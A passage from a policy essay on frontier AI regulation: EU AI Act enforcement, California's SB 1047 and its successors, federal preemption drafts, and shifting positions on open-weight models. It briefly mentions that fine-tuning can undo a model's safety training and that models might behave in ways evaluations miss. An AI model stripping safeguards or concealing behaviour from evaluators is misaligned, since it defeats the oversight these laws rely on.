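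Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported that month. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the law. The Commission expects them to show by other means how they comply, and warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta, like other developers, has until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

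The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can demand documents, inspect models, restrict them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a training summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.

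Developers that release models under an open licence must still provide the summary, so the second set of requests could easily include open-weight companies. Arab48 reports that Chinese firms were among the recipients, but the Commission hasn't named them, and a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. It is therefore hard to tell how the Chinese developers who now lead in open models are responding. Their response is the main test of the model rules, because a law that bound only American and French companies would not cover the strongest downloadable models.

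Since October the Commission has put its most visible questions to closed developers. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, had complained over the summer that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement and warned that the strictest duties still depend on what developers say about themselves. By early December the Commission had announced no fine against a model developer and no order to withdraw a model.

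### The application rules come last

The EU has meanwhile postponed the Act's high-risk duties, the part that sceptics liked. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts will apply from 2 August 2028.

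The result is nearly the reverse of Ng's proposal. In early 2027 the developer of an open model will have to publish a summary of its training data, while a company that uses the model to sort job applications will have no high-risk duties under the Act. Applicants whom the tool rejects unfairly can still rely on older discrimination law. The delay may also have effects after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market before then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives sellers of hiring software a reason to launch early.

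Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be. Both reasons are awkward for the sceptics, because application rules need a standard for each kind of product and a competent regulator in every country, whereas a single office can supervise a few dozen model developers. It has proved much harder to agree on what counts as safe software for hiring people or marking exams than to write a safety standard for a blender, which Ng argued is easy.

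But the model rules were probably easier to start because they require less. Most developers have to produce documents, and the largest mainly have to assess themselves. The rules' on-time start is not evidence that they have prevented any harm.

Europe can also move quickly on applications when the harm is easy to describe. The same amending law banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the law took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. This is application-level regulation much as Ng describes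 it, although it does little to stop someone from making such images at home with a downloaded model.

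## The campaign against California's SB 1047

In February 2024, while the EU was finalizing the AI Act, Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that covered only the most expensive AI models. By the end of August both houses had passed it, the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Researchers, investors and companies had fought over the bill for months, and many of their claims were about earlier versions than the one he vetoed.

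### The final text

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed its main duties on anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Only computing counted toward the $100 million, so a start-up could have spent another $100 million on salaries without being covered. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, would have been far below the computing threshold. Meta's biggest open model of summer 2024, Llama 3.1, was also below it, at 3.8 × 10^25.

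The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did things that would be crimes if a person did them, as well as other harms of comparable gravity.

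A harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public. This resembles the marginal-risk test, but the bill used a better baseline than most developers do. Information available only from another covered model did not count as public, so one company's reckless release could not have lowered the standard for the next company, though models too small for the bill still could have.

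The bill would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training began and to publish it without trade secrets or sensitive details. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model, including versions other people might create by fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards. Before release, the developer had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident, such as a theft of the weights, to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

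The rule on release would have been hardest on developers of open models. A closed developer could argue that its filters and account bans made the risk reasonable, but an open developer would have had to consider what the model could do without them.

The developer also had to be able to shut the model down, which meant stopping its training and switching off every copy the developer controlled. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

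Apart from claims by whistleblowers, only the attorney general could have sued under the bill. Penalties for breaching a developer's duties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol and testing, and how they compared with those of other companies with similarly powerful models.

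Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on all of a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that, responsibility was meant to stay with the original developer. But the drafters, apparently by mistake, also wrote the $10 million minimum into the definition of the fine-tuned copies for which the original developer was responsible. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $200, about what it cost to undo Llama 2's safety training, as neither a covered model nor a covered "derivative". A court might have found a way around this. Even under the literal reading, the original developer still had to test for the effects of fine-tuning and was responsible for harm that the original model had materially enabled.

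### What changed between spring and August

Legislators amended the bill at least nine times, based on the versions listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) and the dates on the California Legislature's version of 16 April. In that April version, they also replaced "Systems" with "Models" in the title, a distinction that Andrew Ng and others would later attack. The bill became narrower on every point that its opponents complained about.

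| | Spring 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable assurance against the listed harms, certified under penalty of perjury | Reasonable care, with a signed statement of compliance |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
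| Shutdown | Wording loose enough to worry open developers about other people's copies | Only copies the developer controls |
| Modified models | Original developer responsible, with no clear limit | Responsibility passes at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board inside an existing agency |

The June amendments added the cost test and a first limit on responsibility for fine-tuned copies. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed the perjury provision, dropped the Frontier Model Division, restricted the penalties and added the $10 million figure. One of the nine seats on the new board was reserved for a member of the open-source community.

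### Who the bill would have caught

Jeremy Howard published an analysis of SB 1047 for Answer.AI, his research company, on 29 April 2024, when the 16 April version of the bill was current. He objected that the bill defined covered models far too broadly, and that it would stop people from publishing models while leaving the big closed companies in place.

Howard had a good point about the definition. The spring text covered any model that could be expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, however cheap it was to make. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. After three years, a developer could match that 2024 model with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, not much more than OpenAI used for gpt-oss. At an assumed $2.50 per chip hour, the 2.1 million hours for gpt-oss cost about $5 million, which many start-ups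 could afford. The June cost test removed this problem, so Howard's objection no longer applied to the bill by August.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a version of the objection that fitted the bill's later text better. In a letter that August, it argued that the thresholds were arbitrary and would shift, so more start-ups would cross them as training became more expensive. The state could have changed the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum training cost for newly trained models would have risen only with inflation. A company that can spend this much on a single training run isn't small in the usual sense. Some of the AI companies that the firm invests in might have reached that level.

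Investors also told founders that they could go to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse a model. The bill never provided for this, though until August a developer who knowingly lied in a certificate could have committed perjury.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media in June that making developers liable for bad uses of their technology would stop them from distributing open models, and that this would kill start-ups and academic research. The bill would have put no duties on academics, because no university was going to spend $100 million on computing for one model. It would have hurt them only if companies such as Meta had stopped giving models away. LeCun was well placed to predict this, but Meta also had an interest in making the prediction. His prediction seems plausible for models above the bill's threshold that failed their tests. The bill would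 have changed nothing for the models academics were using in 2024, which were all below the threshold.

### Liability for other people's misuse

In his early June letter comparing AI models to motors, Ng wrote that developers could be liable if someone used their model to do damage on the scale listed in the bill. He thought it practically impossible for any developer to rule this out.

Even the early June text did not require developers to guarantee that their models couldn't cause such harm. A developer would have broken the law by failing to do what the bill required, and someone else's crime was not enough on its own. But "reasonable assurance" was still a demanding standard, and the science of testing models was so young that nobody could say with confidence what would satisfy it. Ng overstated the rule but was right to worry about it.

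Ng's objection is much weaker after the August amendments. Courts have long applied "reasonable care" to manufacturers, doctors and drivers, and the bill's critics had reason to prefer it to the earlier standard. Under a rule like this, a motor manufacturer who took reasonable care would not have been liable for a bomb built with its motor. Ng still objected to any duty on developers of a general-purpose technology, however mild, and no amendment could have resolved that. The AI Alliance opposed the bill on the same principle. It correctly described the bill as regulating development, which was what Wiener had set out to do.

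Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist sometimes called the godmother of AI, criticised the bill in Fortune in early August, when the 3 July text was current. She argued that it would punish original developers for what others did with their models, that its "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on open models that might disappear, and that universities would lose access to models. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs.

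Her objection to the kill switch is the weakest of these arguments. By August the drafters had made clear that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so the duty would not have applied to a model on a student's laptop. Her worry about original developers was better founded. The amendments that relieved them of responsibility for fine-tuning costing more than $10 million came only later that month, and the final text still left them some responsibility for fine-tuning that cost less. She was also right that the bill ignored bias and faked images, but Wiener had never meant it to deal with those.

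### Wiener's allies, and Anthropic's two letters

Wiener spent much of the summer disputing claims he considered false. In July he wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, that the bill would neither jail developers for unforeseen harm nor ban open models. Yoshua Bengio replied to Li in Fortune, stressing that the bill's duties applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on a model. In a joint letter, he, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for regulating frontier models. Hinton thought it sensibly balanced the technology's promise against its risks.

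The phrase "bare minimum" also explains some of the opposition. A researcher who feared that the law would get stricter had grounds for resisting even a mild version, and many of the bill's supporters did want stricter laws later. Bengio's side could reply that a law should be judged by what it requires now.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, though it would have exempted nearly all their smaller competitors. The theory of regulatory capture would predict that the largest companies would support such a bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead.

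Anthropic at first criticized SB 1047, writing to the legislature in July that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible when something went badly wrong and to prescribe much less in advance, because nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best. It also opposed the proposed Frontier Model Division. The August amendments made many of the changes it wanted, and on 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this. Some supporters of the bill regretted the amendments because they removed most of the state's power to fine a company before anyone was hurt. This loss matters more with an open model, because a fine after the harm does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

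### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons, and they point in opposite directions.

Newsom complained that the bill did "not take into account whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. It would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions", he wrote, if a large system performed them. This is almost exactly Ng's argument. The developer of a large model would have had the same duties whether the model drafted birthday greetings or helped run a power station. Newsom also listed more than a dozen other AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, which dealt with specific, known risks.

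The reasoning works for harms that come from a product's purpose, but SB 1047 addressed other harms. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on use leave a government with "no way to enforce that on users". That is an overstatement, since courts enforce rules on users every day, but it is nearly true for someone running a downloaded model alone.

Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". This argument weakens the sceptics' case, because if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural conclusion is that the state should test more models, including those of the start-ups and universities that the bill did not cover. Wiener had added the $100 million minimum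 largely to reassure those groups, so Newsom was faulting the bill for a concession to its opponents.

One can reconcile the two reasons by regulating each model by what it can do, whatever its size, and each product by its use. Newsom may have had something like this in mind when he asked for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities. But a rule based on capability is still model-level regulation, and it requires someone to test the models. Neither a compute threshold nor a rule about high-risk deployment would cover a small biology model that a hobbyist uses at home.

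Ng praised the veto and took much more comfort from it than Newsom's veto message justified. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", insisted that the state must adopt safety protocols, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. These assurances did not satisfy Wiener, whom Legal Dive quotes as saying that companies building a powerful technology would now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

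### Three state laws that ask for less

Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a group on frontier-model policy. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around those ideas, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Newsom accepted the compute threshold he had criticised. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 drops most of what had alarmed SB 1047's opponents. It doesn't require a shutdown capability or bar the release of a dangerous model, and the state can fine a company for breaking its own published plan but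 not for a catastrophe itself. A company could publish the weights of a very dangerous model without breaking SB 53, provided that its plan allowed this and it disclosed its risk assessments honestly.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after winning changes that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft that came shortly afterward. The similarity of the state laws only partly answered the fear in 2024 that each state would write different rules, because companies now had three statutes to read and could expect more.

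### The federal draft

The technology industry had wanted Congress to override state AI laws for some time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

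On 4 June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI and apply their general laws. The draft used the sceptics' distinction between technology and applications to divide regulation between the federal government and the states.

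It did not adopt their conclusion, though. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes federal duties on development that go further than SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a risk framework and hire a licensed outside organisation to check whether the framework was adequate and whether they followed it. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Ng's objection to regulating models applies to these duties as much as to SB 1047. He would have got what he wanted only if Congress had passed section 121 without the rest.

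The draft preemption bill's effect on open weights would depend heavily on what "development" means. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft would not override state rules on the deployment, distribution, offering or use of AI after deployment. Publishing weights is arguably distribution. If courts agreed, a state couldn't regulate how a company trains a model but might still forbid it from publishing the weights. SB 1047 would then have lost its pre-training duties but kept its ban on dangerous releases, the part open developers feared most.

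The draft would override California's law requiring summaries of training data and part of its law on labelling AI content, neither of which is about catastrophe, according to Trahan's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful on balance. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

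### Where the federal bills stand

The sponsors split up the 269-page draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills, mostly on research and education, cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a narrower limit on the states. They could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk, which SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 cover. A state law on training data would probably still be allowed. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90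 days.

Under the bill, a developer must report the theft of its weights as a critical safety incident, but a developer that deliberately publishes them has no incident to report. Auditors would judge a company's precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas the test in SB 1047 was only whether the risk was unreasonable. Under the newer test, a developer of open models could argue that wide access is a benefit, much as LeCun does when he talks about power. An auditor might then have to weigh cheaper medical software in Kenya against a small chance of an epidemic, with no agreed method.

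On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the limit on states into a minimum standard. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that the federal law would then override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If the federal law required an audit every year, for example, the July text would prevent a state from requiring one every six months, but Trahan's revision would allow it. Her revision would do very little for industry groups that want a single rulebook.

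Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again. As of 1 December 2026, neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act had become law, Trahan had not released the full text of her revision, and the state laws remained in place.

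## Who changed position on open weights in 2025 and 2026, and why

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, Meta was releasing the weights of its best language models, OpenAI had not published a language model's weights since 2019, and the US government was following the NTIA's advice to monitor open-weight models. By the end of 2026, Meta had kept a flagship model closed, OpenAI had released two open-weight models, and the government was promoting American open models while looking for ways to discourage Chinese ones.

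Companies and governments might change position because models have become more dangerous, because they expect to profit, or because they are competing with a rival country. The first two reasons are hard for outsiders to tell apart, since companies that fear misuse and companies that fear competitors will both keep their best models private. The events just before each change can help distinguish them, as can whether the company tied its decision to test results or to its rivals' actions.

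### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg published his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, along with Llama 3.1. He compared Llama to Linux and argued that developers want to adapt their models, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. He said Meta didn't earn its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little. After years of building apps under Apple's iPhone rules, he also didn't want another company to have that kind of control over Meta in AI. On safety he argued, much like LeCun, that institutions with plenty of computing power could keep smaller attackers in check if everyone had similar models. He also argued that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, whose spies could steal them.

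His commitment to openness was always conditional. That April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing models if their abilities changed so much that release became irresponsible. In February 2025 Meta made this a policy in its *Frontier AI Framework*, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta rates the risk "high" if a model would significantly help someone cause one of the catastrophes it has identified, and withholds the model until it has reduced the risk. It rates the risk "critical" and stops development if the model would make possible a catastrophe that the attacker could not otherwise cause. The company best known for open release had thus accepted that openness should depend on how dangerous a model is, and that it had a duty to test for those dangers.

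In a memo of 30 July 2025 on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" for safety reasons. On a call with investors the same day, he said that his thinking hadn't changed much. He also said that some models had become too big for most outsiders to run, and wondered whether publishing those mainly helped competitors.

Meta's commercial reason to keep its weights closed had become much stronger by then. Llama 4 had disappointed developers that April, and Meta expected to spend at least $66 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres and equipment. The computing for its largest Llama 2 model had cost a few million dollars, which made that model much easier to give away.

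LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. He had helped win the internal argument over Llama 2, so the company lost its best-known advocate of openness. But his departure didn't cause the July memo, which came four months earlier, and he left to work on AI that isn't based on language models.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI group, without publishing the weights. Meta's framework doesn't fully explain that decision. Under the framework, Meta isn't supposed to release a model rated "high" in any form until it has reduced the risk, so the framework would be a reason to withhold the weights only if Meta was relying on filters and monitoring that it couldn't attach to downloaded weights. Commercial motives seem the simpler explanation, though both may well have played a part.

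Meta did not give up on open weights, however. It signed the July 2026 letter defending them, and in August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. A Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, lists Muse Glimmer among the American open-weight models, with Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Meta now decides model by model whether to release weights, roughly as Zuckerberg had said it would.

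### OpenAI

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to publish its early research so freely. He said competition was the main reason for the new secrecy and safety would matter more later.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one on many tests. Eleven days later, in a Reddit question session, Sam Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new strategy wasn't the company's top priority. He also said that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years. No new evidence had emerged in those eleven days that open models were safer than they had seemed, but OpenAI had learned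 that customers could get a model nearly as good as its own for free.

Safety did affect the release. In July 2025 Altman postponed it to allow more tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI then tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, and the results helped it decide to release the model. A bad result could have stopped the release, but the tests don't explain why OpenAI wanted an open model.

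Altman explained that partly in national terms. When OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, he said he was excited for people to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". The White House had called for leading American open models less than two weeks earlier. But OpenAI did not release the weights of its much stronger GPT-5, which it launched two days after gpt-oss. It had compared the larger gpt-oss model to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models.

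OpenAI had been warning Washington about powerful open-weight models, but by the end of July 2026 it had signed the letter against restricting them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* pointed out that OpenAI still depended on selling closed models, and suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its view. Anthropic also earns its revenue from closed models, and both companies were preparing to go public.

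OpenAI's signature doesn't fit that prediction well, but the signatories only asked the government not to impose premature restrictions, and none of them promised to publish anything. OpenAI could sign, keep its best models closed and still ask Congress for tests before release. In August its president again warned about open models that are good at hacking. The reading that best fits these facts is that OpenAI now accepts open models as a second product line and wants to be seen defending them, while it sells its strongest models as before.

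### Washington's support for American open models

President Trump's administration backed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan says that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and therefore have "geostrategic value". It left the decision to publish with the developer, but called for the government to help start-ups and academics get computing power and to encourage small businesses to use open models. The plan dealt mainly with whose open models the world would use, while the NTIA under Biden had examined whether the danger of open weights was large enough to justify restrictions.

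The administration applied this preference to its testing policy. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials showed AI companies the framework for these tests. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed American press reports that developers would voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, according to the framework, nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them.

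That assurance concedes little, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Exempting open models from pre-release tests matters much more. An American company could publish an open model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 without showing it to the government first, while a company with a closed model, which it can still switch off, faces a review. CAISI does test open models, but it finished testing GLM-5.2 only after the model's release.

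The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua reported that officials could later review open-weight models whose abilities increase sharply. The White House hasn't published the framework, and it was still unclear in mid-October which models it covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Tech Brew, in *The White House sets open weights free*, interpreted the exemption as a possible sign that the administration wants more homegrown open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition. If he is right, some in the White House share LeCun's worry about concentrated power, though they are thinking mainly of American customers.

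The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would require the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from using American open models and to develop policies that help those models compete. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for security, accuracy, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and any help they give with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, then publish a comparison of their cost, performance and popularity with those of American models. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* dates the bill's introduction in the House to 27 August 2026. A subcommittee approved it on 1 September, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, a release from the office of its Republican sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026).

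Whether an open model is "qualified" under the Act depends on who developed and released it. As Evans's office describes the bill, the department would have to assess the safeguards on a Chinese model but not those on an American one. This distinction makes sense for censorship or hidden loyalties but very little sense for biological weapons, because someone planning an attack doesn't care where the model came from.

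By early December 2026 there was no sign of a vote in the full committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire unless both houses pass it before the new Congress meets.

### The debate over Chinese models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Wire China reports that within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for designing web pages and other user interfaces, a first for a Chinese model. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. Stored as compactly as that model's weights, they would fill roughly 1.4 tebibytes and require about 20 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each just to hold them. Hardly anyone can run that at home, so most users need a company to host the model, and that company can be regulated.

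In 2025, according to Axios, the administration weighed an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials also discussed a warning from the National Security Agency and adding Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access unless the government granted a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes how K3 revived these discussions. The open letter came a week after K3's release. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that the letter appealed to American competitiveness and mentioned neither China nor Moonshot.

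When Reuters reported on the question in November, the administration hadn't restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its open models. It was considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Such a rule would apply to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through American providers that keep its data separate. In September, Reuters had found a US government website using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

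Lawmakers wanted to go further. On 1 October, two representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, for example by fine-tuning or distillation. Neither measure had become law by early December.

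On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, and which the country then spent billions of dollars removing. They found that companies choose Chinese models for their price, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them. Their first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

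The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A carrier has to physically replace its masts and equipment, but a company can often switch AI models by changing some software and repeating its tests. Nobody in Beijing can turn off weights that run on American machines, either. The chairmen argue more convincingly that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. If so, that weakens the argument that public weights let outsiders find such faults. The same would be true of an American open model with a hidden flaw, although its developer would be easier to question.

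The chairmen also claim that much of China's progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in July that the government could sanction companies that stole intellectual property by distillation. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October that its new defences had cut the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and comments by David Sacks suggested that such measures might reduce the need for the government to act. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. But if distillation matters as much as the chairmen think, defences like these could keep open models further behind closed ones without any law about weights.

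The government can also restrict access to chips. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Such a rule slows development of the next model but does not affect K3.

### China

DeepSeek also influenced its Chinese rivals. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would open its next main model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 that July. Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder and other business leaders in February 2025, and the government endorsed open-source AI in its national "AI Plus" policy that August.

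The Chinese companies had good commercial reasons to publish their weights. They have fewer advanced chips than their American competitors, and many foreign customers won't send data to a server in China. If a company publishes its weights, the customer supplies the chips and keeps the data. Airbnb's arrangement with its American providers is an example. The company can still earn money, since many customers would rather pay someone to run the model. Days after K3's release, Moonshot reported that demand was pushing its processors to their limit, and it was considering selling shares to the public.

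Usage figures suggest that the strategy works. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, cites a Xinhua report that open-weight models handled 54 per cent of the text on the developer platform Vercel on 25 August, and a record 62 per cent three days earlier, mostly because of Chinese models. The Hindustan Times article reports that the three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, another platform, were Chinese. Both sets of figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they measure text rather than spending, so they make cheap models look more successful than they are.

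Global Times accuses the United States of double standards for promoting its own open models while publicising the dangers of foreign ones. That is a fair description of the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The newspaper's portrayal of China's own policy as simple sharing is less convincing. The House chairmen see open release as a deliberate strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent, and say that China has begun to profit from it. The two accounts differ more on motive than on the facts, and a government can want other countries both to benefit from its technology and to rely on it.

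The day after Moonshot released K3, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and in the same speech warned about how fast AI was advancing. The Wire China argued that the emphasis on open weights had suited both Beijing and the industry so far, but that limits might now be necessary.

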